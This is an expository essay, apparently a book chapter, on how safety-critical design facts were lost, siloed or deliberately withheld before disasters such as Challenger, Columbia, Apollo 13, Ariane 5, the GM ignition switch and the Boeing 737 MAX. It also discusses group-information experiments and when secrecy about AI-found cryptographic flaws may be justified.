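On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing another seven people. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing, which let in superheated air during re-entry. Foam had also come off on earlier flights, and NASA no longer considered it a safety threat. A few days after the accident, the shuttle program manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a similar piece and dismissed it as a probable cause, saying, "We were comfortable with it."

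The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same mixed, weak and routine signals in the foam's history, and the same pressure from budgets and schedules. The commission on Challenger had called for a central safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office without that authority, and each space center kept its own safety organization, funded by the activities it oversaw. NASA hired more safety staff after Challenger but later cut their numbers again. According to Vaughan, the board's statement of organizational causes would fit Challenger as well, except for one item, an informal chain of command that operated outside NASA's rules.

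Columbia also differed in that nobody knew about the hole in the wing, so asking around would not have revealed it. NASA would have had to take pictures, because the cameras that filmed the foam strike had no clear view of the damaged area. Choo describes three separate requests for images of the shuttle in orbit. The mission's managers turned them all down because the requests had not come through the proper channels, because they did not believe that foam could do critical damage, and because they worried about delay. As far as the general hazard goes, Columbia was still a step 2 accident like Challenger, since NASA knew that foam fell off and hit the shuttle.

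The board's agreement with Vaughan is weaker confirmation of her theory than it appears, because she worked on its staff as a researcher and writer, and the board systematically compared its evidence with her account of Challenger. But the funding of the safety offices and the refusal of the images are facts that do not depend on her theory. She had also warned at the end of her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, that economic strain had returned to NASA and that history was repeating itself.

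Two accidents also cannot show how often structural secrecy leads to disaster. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in a passage that *Barry Turner* quotes, complained that investigators study systems that failed and ignore similar ones that did not. Every large organization has specialists and gives senior people short summaries, and the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Vaughan later studied air traffic control, which a biographical note to Vaughan (2024) describes as her "negative case", a system that mostly gets things right.

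### Did managers override a warning?

The presidential commission on Challenger, led by former attorney general William Rogers, had a simpler explanation. It concluded that managers had ignored worried engineers for years to keep to the schedule. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by teleconference not to fly below 53°F. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that Thiokol's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled the engineers. NASA's middle managers did not tell their superiors about the dispute, and the shuttle lifted off at 36°F. If the commission was right, the engineers understood the hazard and Challenger belongs at step 1.

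Vaughan has a good reply for the earlier years. Boisjoly himself had agreed before the teleconference that the boosters were an acceptable risk. She also found that, of the fifteen working engineers who took part in the teleconference, the commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch. The commission had three months to finish and relied on staff to condense the interviews and recommend whom to call, so its members had some of the same trouble as NASA's top reviewers.

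The evening before the launch is harder to fit into her account. Some engineers clearly feared that the cold would stop the O-rings from sealing, but they lacked the data to show it, partly because, as the commission found, nobody had carefully analyzed the flight history. By Halpern and Moses's strict definition, they did not know that the joint would fail, because they could not rule out that it would seal. If a well-founded fear counts as understanding, Challenger belongs at step 1 for those few hours. The engineers' objection did not reach senior managers, who later testified that they would have stopped the launch if they had known of it.

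Allinson goes further than the commission and says that the engineers voted unanimously against launching. He gives no source for the vote, and his claim conflicts with Vaughan's count, which she based on transcripts from all 34 participants. His complaint about the burden of proof is much stronger. The engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe, when the people who wanted to risk seven lives should have had to show that it was safe. This was bad practice, and it is also what we would expect from normalization. Flying with O-ring damage had been accepted for years, so the people who objected had to justify themselves.

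Allinson also accuses Vaughan of inconsistency, because she writes that top NASA officials purposefully weakened the internal safety system but treats the result as a routine mistake. For Allinson, the word "mistake" hides the choices that particular people made, including the choice of a booster design that had ranked last of four on engineering grounds. He is right that people created the structure at NASA. Officials decided to cut safety staff and testing, and they are answerable for that. But cutting a safety budget does not tell an official that an O-ring is about to fail. The officials could be to blame for the cuts without having hidden anything about the O-rings, and Vaughan's claim about secrecy requires only that they hid nothing. She does not think that all organizational wrongdoing is innocent error, and in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*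 she allows that calculated rule-breaking may be common.

Finally, Allinson calls Vaughan's account deterministic, and some of her sentences do read that way. He quotes her as writing that the participants were unlikely to have reached any other decision, given the cultures they belonged to. When Vaughan sent her draft to the people she had interviewed, only Boisjoly objected to her interpretation. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. In *System Effects* she argues more moderately that structure strongly influences what people do without fully determining it, and that both accidents might have been prevented. Her own evidence favors the moderate view. The booster engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had once before delayed a launch for two months, with NASA's consent.

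## Design facts that stayed in one team or contract

Before the Challenger accident, news of the O-ring damage had reached almost everyone at NASA except the astronauts. In other accidents, the fact that would have warned the testers never got beyond one team or contractor. No single team designs a whole spacecraft or car. Each team hands the next a document, such as a specification, a software requirement or a parts list, which that team uses to build and test its part. If the document leaves out a fact that would reveal a danger, the team receiving it usually can't tell, because the document looks just like one for a part that has no such danger.

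### The wrong switch on Apollo 13

In April 1970, nearly 56 hours into Apollo 13's flight to the Moon, one of the spacecraft's oxygen tanks caught fire and failed. The crew had to abandon the landing but returned safely. The tank contained electric heaters with two thermostatic switches that were meant to cut the current at about 80°F.

North American Aviation built the spacecraft, Beech Aircraft made the oxygen tanks, and Metals and Controls Corporation made the switches for Beech. NASA's *Apollo Spacecraft Program Management Systems* traces the orders that passed between them. In 1962, North American specified a design for the spacecraft's 28-volt supply, and Beech ordered switches to match. North American then designed ground equipment that ran the heaters at 65 volts, so that the launch crew at Kennedy Space Center could pressurize the tanks faster. It told Beech about the higher voltage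 in February 1965. In July, Beech sent Metals and Controls a revised specification that did not change the switches' rating.

The switches were rated for 30 volts. At 65 volts they worked as long as they stayed closed, but an arc would weld them shut if they began to open. This did no harm for years because crews used the heaters only in fairly full tanks, where the cold oxygen kept the switches closed. In March 1970, one of Apollo 13's tanks would not empty normally after a countdown rehearsal, so the launch crew boiled the oxygen off by running the heaters for about eight hours. The switches welded shut. According to the Apollo 13 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations, and Recommendations*, the heater tube probably reached about 1,000°F in places and badly damaged the insulation on nearby wires. During the flight, a short circuit in those wires set the insulation on fire.

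North American knew the voltage, and Metals and Controls knew the rating of the switches it sold. Beech had both figures in writing, but nobody there noticed the mismatch, possibly because North American had asked for 65 volts only during pressurization, when the switches would be cold and closed. The accident belongs at step 3 of the five-step scale, where different people held different pieces of the information.

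Any test that made the switches open with 65 volts running through them would have exposed the fault. Beech had only opened and closed them in an oven, without the heater current. The launch crew could also have noticed the fault, because an ammeter on the heater control panel would have shown that the current never stopped.

By 1970, NASA and North American had five levels of review for design changes to the spacecraft, and Beech had its own board. Because such boards review changes, they were poorly suited to catching Beech's mistake, which was failing to make one.

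The launch crew also discussed the tank with people at North American, Beech and NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston. The Apollo 13 Review Board's *Review and Analysis of Apollo 13 Accident* describes these discussions as mostly about a loose tube in the tank's filling line. Many of the participants did not know how long the heaters had run, and those who did know never considered heat damage. The board concluded that NASA would have replaced the tank if it had known that the heaters had run for so long with failed switches. A replacement would have taken at least 45 hours, and at the end of March the launch was still twelve days away.

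### Mars Polar Lander and Ariane 5

NASA's Mars Polar Lander disappeared during its landing in December 1999. A sensor in each of its three legs had to detect the ground so that the computer could shut off the engines. Engineers knew that the sensors also gave a false touchdown signal when the legs unfolded during the descent, but this was left out of the requirement that the programmers worked from. The official inquiry by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, concluded that the false signals were the most probable cause of the loss (*Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander*, 2000), and the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team agreed. The computer would have treated the signals as a landing and shut off the engines in mid-air.

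Nobody can be certain why the lander was lost, because it could not transmit during its descent. The laboratory's board found the evidence for an early engine shutdown compelling, but no flight data confirm it, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*. Other causes remain possible, including a landing site that no lander could have survived.

Engineers ran a test that could have revealed the false signals. The journalist Graham Warwick reported that they had wired the touchdown sensors incorrectly, so the signals did not appear, and that they never repeated the test with the correct wiring. Someone who knew how the legs affected the sensors would have had a strong reason to insist on a second run, but it may have seemed like a formality to someone who had only the written requirement.

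The European rocket Ariane 5 made its first flight on June 4, 1996. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, at an altitude of about 3,700 meters, it veered off course, broke up and exploded, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). Its guidance units ran software from an older rocket, Ariane 4. One function aligned each unit before launch. Because of an Ariane 4 requirement, it kept running for about 40 seconds after liftoff, when Ariane 5 no longer needed it.

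The function calculated a value related to horizontal speed and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Early in its flight, Ariane 5 reached much higher horizontal speeds than Ariane 4. The value grew too large to convert, the software had no protection against this, and the unit shut itself down as its designers had specified. The backup unit had identical hardware and software, and it failed at almost the same moment.

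The conversion had been harmless on Ariane 4, so only someone who knew both the software and the new trajectory could have seen the hazard. People working on the rocket knew both, but the specification for the guidance units left out Ariane 5's trajectory, according to BTW Media's summary of the board's findings. Running the real units on that trajectory would have revealed the failure, but engineers used simulated outputs in place of the units in the full system tests. Investigators later reproduced the failure by calculation, which suggests that the project already had the information needed to predict it.

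In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the computer scientist Gérard Le Lann (1996) rejected what he took to be the board's conclusion, that poor software engineering caused the accident. He argued that the failure was one of system engineering, and that neither the software's specification nor its design was the real cause. His view has some support, because the same code had worked well on Ariane 4. But the disagreement is mostly about whose job it was to combine the two facts. Both readings put Ariane 5 at step 3, and Mars Polar Lander belongs there too.

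In all three spacecraft, engineers ran a test that came close to exposing the problem but differed from real conditions in the way that mattered. Beech used an oven instead of a 65-volt supply, the lander's sensors were wired incorrectly, and the Ariane team used simulated guidance data. The wiring was an accident, but the other two substitutions are what we would expect when people plan tests from documents that omit the crucial fact. The switch's specification listed only 28 volts, so people planning a test from it had no reason to apply 65.

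### The General Motors ignition switch

General Motors (GM) fitted the Chevrolet Cobalt and other cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. The key could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which stalled the engine and disabled the airbags. GM's failure to fix the switch allegedly led to at least 13 deaths. The company hired Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why it had taken so long to act. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) describes two facts that the people investigating the problem had lacked.

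One such fact was that the defective switch in GM's Cobalt disabled the airbags. GM's engineers knew early on that the car could stall, and Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* recounts that a Cobalt quality manager had a stall himself in a test car. Because the engineers did not realize that the airbags would fail, they did not see a safety defect. Valukas told the Senate Commerce Committee that they debated in various committees whether a fix was worth the cost. One of these committees should have caught the mistake, since GM had staffed it with engineers from different vehicle systems so that they could recognize when a problem in one system affected another.

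Somebody at GM must have known that the airbags needed the ignition on, because GM designed the car. A tester could have found this out by turning the key back in a moving test car and checking whether the airbags still had power. In this respect the case is also at step 3.

Valukas may have been too lenient with GM. The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, accused him in *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014) of omitting evidence that GM's top management considered stalling a safety defect in itself. The Los Angeles Times' *GM inquiry into defective ignition switch draws fire* (2014) supports the group by reporting that GM deliberately kept the word "stalling" out of a service bulletin about the switch, because customers would have taken it for a safety issue. If the engineers had reason to think a stall was dangerous even with working airbags, their ignorance about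 the airbags explains much less of the delay.

The second missing fact was that the switch had changed. *Blame for 'switch from hell' falls heavily on one GM engineer* (Automotive News Europe, 2014) reports that Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the switch, approved the original in 2002 knowing that it fell short of GM's specifications. In April 2006 he approved a stronger spring and plunger for the 2007 model. Fortune (2014) reports that no paperwork accompanied the change and that the part number stayed the same. An earlier modification, for cars that would not start in the cold, had received a new number.

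In 2007 John Sprague, an engineer who worked with GM's liability defense team, noticed that the airbag problems stopped after that model year. CBS News reports that he wondered whether the switch was different. The switch had been changed, but it kept the same part number, so the old and new versions appeared identical, and in 2009 DeGiorgio denied having approved a change. GM understood the extent of the problem only after a victim's attorney X-rayed switches from older and newer Cobalts and found differences. GM then took almost another year to start the recalls.

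GM could have made the same comparison in 2007 with two switches and a torque gauge. It could also have asked the supplier, Delphi, whose emails eventually showed when the part had changed. Others at GM besides DeGiorgio had the information. According to a footnote in Valukas's report, cited by Insurance Journal (2014), a handful of engineers in other departments had received copies of emails about the new part but apparently did not absorb what they said.

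The part change belongs at step 2 because several people knew of it without seeing why it mattered. DeGiorgio belongs at step 1 if he remembered authorizing the change, but he has said under oath that he does not. If he did remember, GM's investigators faced concealment by one man as well as a gap between departments. GM has since stopped letting one person order a part change alone, according to WardsAuto's *GM Pledges to Fix Safety ‘Failures,’ But Questions Remain*.

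### Why meetings fail to bring the facts out

GM's committees and the discussions before Apollo 13 brought together people who might have pieced the danger together. Psychologists use hidden-profile tasks, with the facts scattered among the members, to study why such meetings fail. (Researchers have since tried them on AI agents too.)

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A's profile had eight good points, four bad and four neutral, while B's and C's each had four good, four bad and eight neutral. In some groups, every student read the full profiles. In the others, the four students had all the facts between them, but each read only two of A's good points along with all four bad ones. In some of these groups, every student's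 facts favored B. In the rest, two students had facts favoring B and two had facts favoring C.

| What the students read | Students who preferred A before talking | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|
| All the facts | 67% | 83% of 18 groups |
| Scattered facts, with B looking best | 25% | 24% of 21 groups |
| Scattered facts, with opinion split between B and C | 21% | 12% of 17 groups |

The students knew that others in their group might have different information, and they only had to mention what they knew. But talking mostly reinforced what they already thought. In the groups where B looked best, support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% afterward. Seven groups with scattered facts chose A, but each had at least two members who preferred A from the start.

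Stasser and Titus give two reasons. People tend to recall and argue for facts that support the choice they already favor, and facts that everyone has are more likely to come up because more people can mention them. Suppose that each of four members independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one member knows comes up 30% of the time, while a fact that all four know comes up about 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴).

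Lu, Yuan and McLeod found the same result in a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*.

In some ways, four students at a table had an easier task than employees of a company like General Motors. Everyone with a relevant fact was in the room, and all the facts fitted on a few pages. At a large company, the person with the fact may not be at the meeting, or may not know it is happening. The experiments therefore cannot explain why Beech ordered the wrong switches, or why the Ariane specification omitted the trajectory. They are much more like the telephone calls about Apollo 13, in which people from four organizations concentrated on one explanation, the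 loose tube, and hardly mentioned the facts about the heaters.

In other ways the students had a harder time, because they had no job titles to show who might know what. An engineer at GM could at least look for the airbag department. Engineers also often know one another, which seems to help. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a case with several suspects. Groups that included people who knew each other were the most likely to identify the culprit when members held different clues, but groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues.

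The problem is probably worse in larger groups. In the calculation above, the chance that someone mentions a fact everyone knows rises to 99.9% in a group of twenty, while the chance for a fact only one person knows stays at 30%. The experiments have mostly involved small groups. In them, groups of about eight have had longer discussions than groups of about three and talked more about shared facts, but have not reliably made better decisions. This is some reason to doubt that GM's problem was having too few people on its committees. However, no experiment of this kind has measured how often a company of thousands loses a fact.

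Several things seem to help, most directly getting people to talk about what only they know. In Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998), groups of three decided which of two professors had received a nomination for a teaching award, and only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, drawing on a 2004 review, recommends that members try to recall what they know before the meeting. It also lists disagreement as a help, but Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help the groups split between B and C and did not find that it did.

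A group may search harder if its members believe there is a correct answer. Stasser later tested this with a murder mystery in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, telling some groups that they had enough evidence to identify the culprit and others that they did not. This is encouraging for engineers, because whether a switch will open at 65 volts has a definite answer. GM's committees, however, were debating whether a repair was worth the money, which is a matter of judgment.

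Other experiments suggest that almost half of groups would miss the right answer even if their members shared every fact, because people judge new information by what they already prefer. Having the information also didn't help the GM engineers who received the emails about the new switch.

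## Design facts withheld by decision

Whether anyone at GM concealed the new ignition switch depends on what one engineer remembers. In other cases, documents show that people who knew a design fact decided not to disclose it. People can withhold a fact in several ways, which affect testers differently.

### Lying, omitting, reclassifying and not looking

The simplest way to withhold a design fact is to lie about it. From 1993, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled most of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while claiming in its paperwork to use an approved medical gel. Inspectors gave ten days' notice of their visits, and the company hid the evidence before they came. Chernov (2015), a specialist in crisis communication, writes in *Causes of Failures in Intra- and Inter-organizational Risk Information Transmission* that the fraud lasted seventeen years, until inspectors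 happened to find six discarded containers.

A company can also withhold a design fact. The developers of the reactor used at Chernobyl kept its design defects secret and concealed accidents at some plants from operators at others. In 1986, Chernobyl's operators tested a reactor under extreme conditions in which those defects became dangerous.

When rules list what a company must report, the company can withhold a fact by defining it as not reportable. For example, it can describe a new feature as a variation on an old one. Nobody has to say anything false, and the company can later show that it complied.

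Finally, a company can choose not to investigate a hazard. According to Chernov, the Italian electricity company SADE began building the Vajont dam in 1957 without serious research into the geology of the surrounding mountains. Geologists later warned of a possible slide of more than 200 million cubic meters, and the project's architect and chief engineer asked them to moderate their conclusions. In 1963 a landslide filled the reservoir, and the resulting wave killed at least 1,921 people.

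The sociologist Linsey McGoey calls this sort of refusal to look "strategic ignorance", a term she also applies to companies that hide evidence they already have. She defined it for New Humanist as the ability to "exploit the unknowns in any environment" to gain or keep power. McGoey (2012) argues in *The logic of strategic ignorance* that ignorance can be an asset, partly because it helps institutions deny liability after a crisis. Her main case is the American licensing of Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure.

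Somebody still knows a fact that has been lied about, omitted or reclassified, so the hazard is an unknown known. A tester who questioned everyone would find it if they answered honestly. When a company refuses to look for a hazard, there may be nobody who knows about it. If the pump maker had stopped its trials at thirty days because it feared what a longer run would show, its own decision would have made the swelling of the seal an unknown unknown.

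American courts have a partial answer to strategic ignorance in what lawyers call the "ostrich instruction", under which deliberately avoiding knowledge of one's own illegal actions is no defense. McGoey credits this principle with the convictions of executives at the energy company Enron, but she considers that case fairly isolated. She also points out that nobody can measure how often strategic ignorance works, because the most successful examples are never detected.

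### What Boeing knew about MCAS

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of how Boeing designed the aircraft and how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved it.

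The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s, and their size and position made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings. The pilots could counter MCAS with the trim switches on their control columns, but it started again a few seconds after they let go. On the Lion Air flight it pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

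The same Lion Air aircraft had nearly crashed the day before. A third pilot in the jump seat recognized the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but not that the crew had used the cutout switches, so the next crew didn't have the information most likely to save them.

MCAS had become much more powerful during its development. Boeing's original version worked only at high speed, required both a high g-force and a high angle of attack, and could move the stabilizer by about 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016, two senior managers, Keith Leverkuhn and Michael Teal, approved a redesign that extended MCAS to low speeds, let it move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, and removed the g-force requirement. One bad sensor could therefore set it off soon after takeoff.

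Boeing had evidence that pilots might not cope with an unexpected MCAS activation. In a 2012 simulator trial, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to one, and found the condition "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. The trial involved only one pilot and the weaker version of MCAS, but the result was a good reason to run more trials, especially after the redesign. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Another internal warning, in 2016, was about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, which were central to both crashes.

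The hazard belongs at step 1 of the five-step scale because people at Boeing had described how MCAS could cause a disaster. Boeing seems to have treated it as Aven's third kind of surprise, an event that analysts have judged too improbable to matter. The company expected pilots to recognize the fault and respond in time, although most of them did not know that MCAS existed.

Pilots of the 737 MAX did not know about MCAS because Boeing had played it down. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing Speed Trim system. According to the minutes, there might be "a greater certification and training impact" if they emphasized it as a new function. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if that training was required.

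In March 2016, hours after the redesign of MCAS was approved, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash.

The House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA about the simulator trial. Boeing had no legal duty to report it, but the committee's staff called the silence "inexcusable" and saw it as a strong argument for requiring disclosure.

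### Decision and structure in the MAX case

The committee's Democratic majority staff describe a "culture of concealment" at Boeing. The committee's Republicans called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the 2013 minutes are Boeing's own, and they show a deliberate choice.

The removal of MCAS from the manual is more ambiguous. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, requested it on the grounds that MCAS operated only far outside normal flight, which had been true of the original design. The House committee could not establish whether the redesign and the request were coordinated. In November 2016, after a simulator session, Forkner wrote to a colleague that MCAS was now active at low speed and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The message seems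 to mean that Forkner, who was responsible for telling the FAA about pilot training, learned of the redesign by accident, eight months late.

Forkner's silence after that session is harder to attribute to organizational structure. Federal prosecutors charged him with defrauding Boeing's airline customers by deceiving the FAA. His lawyers said that the message described a faulty simulator and that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. The verdict means that prosecutors failed to prove he committed a crime. It did not settle whether the FAA had the information it needed.

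Boeing itself had admitted in January 2021, in an agreement to postpone its prosecution, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decides how much training pilots need. Prosecutors later accused Boeing of breaking the agreement, and in 2024 it agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. The Justice Department then reached a new settlement, worth about $1.1 billion, and asked to drop the case. The judge doubted that the settlement served the public but dismissed the case in November 2025, so no jury decided whether the company had committed fraud.

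According to the 2021 agreement, other Boeing employees had told FAA staff about the expansion of MCAS, so this was not simply a case of concealment. Those staff judged whether the aircraft was airworthy, and a different office set the training. That office could have got the information by asking them. This looks like Vaughan's structural secrecy, and the House committee likewise blamed "poor, disjointed" communication among FAA offices.

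The FAA's oversight of Boeing was also weak. The agency relied on authorized representatives, Boeing employees who were supposed to act for the FAA. Four of them knew about the 2012 simulator trial. One had agreed with the 2013 plan to play down MCAS, and another had raised the 2016 concerns within Boeing but not with the FAA. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who responded reported "undue pressure".

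A company can deliberately withhold a design fact without knowing what hazard it is hiding. Boeing employees deliberately hid the fact that MCAS was an important new function, because training was expensive, but the evidence does not show that they expected anyone to die. Structure then helped hide the hazard, because the people best placed to question these employees' assumptions about pilots now had little reason to look at MCAS.

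Both kinds of secrecy explain the first crash better than the second. Within two weeks of the Lion Air accident, Boeing had described MCAS to airlines. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its life. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it only on March 13, 2019, three days after the Ethiopian crash.

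### The DC-10 cargo door

Half a century earlier, an engineer had written an unusually clear description of a hazard in the McDonnell Douglas DC-10. The plane's rear cargo door opened outward, and a baggage handler could force its handle shut when the latches had not fully closed. If the door then blew out in flight, the hold would lose pressure and the cabin floor would collapse onto the cables that controlled the tail.

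This happened to an American Airlines DC-10 near Windsor, Ontario, on June 12, 1972. The floor collapsed only partly, and the crew landed with some of the controls gone. Convair had built the fuselage and doors as a subcontractor. Fifteen days after the accident, Dan Applegate, an engineering director there, wrote a memo to his superiors. He thought it inevitable that more doors would come open over the next twenty years, and added, "I would expect this to usually result in the loss of the airplane."

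Applegate's superior did not dispute the facts. He replied that Convair had "an interesting legal and moral problem", because it might have to pay for the repairs if it raised the matter with McDonnell Douglas. Convair's managers did not pass the memo on. On March 3, 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost its cargo door after leaving Paris, and all 346 people aboard died.

The memo makes the accident an obvious case of step 1, but sending it to the FAA might not have prevented the crash. The FAA already knew what had happened over Windsor. The National Transportation Safety Board had recommended a door that could not be locked improperly, and vents to relieve the pressure on the floor. The head of the FAA instead accepted an informal promise from McDonnell Douglas to fix the doors, so the changes were not compulsory. Factory records listed the modifications to the Turkish aircraft's door as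 complete, but workers had not finished them.

Withholding information probably mattered more before the DC-10 entered service. The journalists Paul Eddy, Elaine Potter and Bruce Page recount in *Destination Disaster* (1976) that Convair drafted an analysis in 1969 showing how a door failure could destroy the aircraft, and that McDonnell Douglas left the analysis out of what it gave the FAA. In 1970 a door blew out during a pressure test on the ground, and part of the floor collapsed. The FAA could still have demanded a different door before any passengers flew.

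### Chernov and Sornette's comparison

Cases like these suggest that concealment is a common cause of disasters. Dmitry Chernov and the risk researcher Didier Sornette, of ETH Zurich, made the most ambitious attempt to study it across industries. Chernov became interested in 2007, when a manager at the Russian power company RusHydro asked him what executives should do when their subordinates would not give them reliable information. Headquarters had resorted to using the company's security service as a second source. In 2009 a turbine broke loose at one of RusHydro's hydropower stations and 75 workers died. The station's managers had known about abnormal vibrations for months, but neither they nor the security service had told headquarters.

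Chernov and Sornette selected 45 major disasters since the start of the twentieth century and studied 25 of them in detail. They describe three patterns: subordinates send reassuring reports upward, managers ignore warnings from below, or executives hide a known defect from the people who operate the system. They list about 30 causes, including a "no bad news" culture, fear of looking incompetent, national security secrecy and a lack of incentives for whistleblowers.

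Their list helps explain how information gets lost, but it does not show how much of the loss is deliberate, because they use "concealment" both for deliberate secrecy and for facts hidden by complexity or miscommunication. They include Challenger, although on Vaughan's evidence the O-ring problem could look harmless without anyone at NASA hiding anything. They also describe the GM ignition switch case as concealment, but Valukas found that many of the engineers involved had not understood the switch.

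A bigger limitation is that they selected disasters in which failures to pass on risk information "played a dominant role", which guaranteed their finding that such failures were important. They acknowledge that their picture may be biased, and set out four possibilities to address this.

| | Disaster | No disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate concealment | The kind of case they studied | Routine, and mostly undiscovered |
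| No deliberate concealment | The Concorde crash and the sinking of the Ocean Ranger oil rig, among others | Ordinary organizations that work well |

To find out whether concealment makes disasters more likely, one would need to count the companies with and without disasters, both among those that concealed something and among those that did not. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 companies conceal something and nine of them have disasters, while one of the other 100 does. Nine in ten disasters would then follow concealment, but both groups would have the same disaster rate, 1%. The real rate may well be higher among companies that conceal something, but Chernov and Sornette cannot tell us whether it is, or what share of all disasters involved concealment.

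### When secrecy may be justified

People sometimes have good reasons to withhold a design fact. A manual that described everything would bury the important warnings, and Chernov and Sornette list frequent false alarms among the reasons people fail to act on real ones. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, argued after the crashes that MCAS was part of how the airplane handled and did not need separate training. That is at best a reason to keep a pilot's manual short, not to keep the 2012 trial from the FAA, whose staff had the time and expertise to use it.

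Secrecy is most defensible when someone could use the withheld fact to cause harm. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk.

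A little over four months later, the company kept its methods secret. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that tests of unreleased models had led each company, independently, to weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. These are flaws in the mathematics itself, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They have restricted access to the findings and named no algorithms. They say the public faces no immediate threat and a newer set of standards designed to resist quantum computers is unaffected.

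Judging by public statements, nobody knew of these weaknesses before, so they went from step 5 to step 1 within a few months. Nearly everyone who depends on the cryptography still doesn't know about them.

This secrecy is much easier to defend than Boeing's, because publishing an attack on encryption would help thieves and spies while banks and hospitals were still replacing their systems. Publishing the 2012 trial would not have helped anyone crash an airplane. The companies also told a government that could act, and they advised the public to move to the newer standards, which works without knowing the details of the attack, while Lion Air's pilots had no such advice about MCAS.

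The secrecy still prevents outsiders from judging how serious the weaknesses are, and official descriptions differ. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat", while the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement the same day that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. These descriptions are compatible if the danger is serious but not yet close, which readers cannot check.

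Secrecy may not last long either. Two companies independently found weaknesses in recent months, which suggests that a third could. The companies also note that American labs are not the only ones doing research, and they plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by the middle of 2027. A hospital that cannot replace all its systems by then has to guess which to replace first if it doesn't know the names of the algorithms.

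## Hazards no one knew about: Downer's epistemic accidents

In the Apollo 13 and 737 MAX cases, somebody could have told the testers a fact that mattered. John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, studies accidents that no one could have warned the testers about. In *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), he observes that most disaster researchers follow Barry Turner in assuming that there were warning signs, and then ask why people missed them. Downer thinks some accidents have no warning signs anyone could recognize beforehand, so even a perfectly run organization would have such accidents.

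### What every test leaves out

Downer's argument begins with testing. A safety test has to differ from real use, because its purpose is to find a danger before it can hurt anyone. Testers try to reproduce every real-world condition that might affect the result, but the list of such conditions has no end, as Downer (2019) points out in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, and testers can control only some of them. They choose which ones based on their theory of how the system works. If they believe that a fuselage wears out because of changes in pressure, they will vary the pressure and ignore the salt in the air.

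That theory may be false even when the evidence for it is good. Another test cannot settle for certain whether it is true, because its designer must again decide what to leave out. Philosophers call this the problem of relevance. When designers and testers rely on the same false theory, the system has a flaw and the test omits the conditions that would expose it. If the flaw later causes an accident, Downer calls that accident epistemic, meaning that it happened because engineers held a false belief for good reasons.

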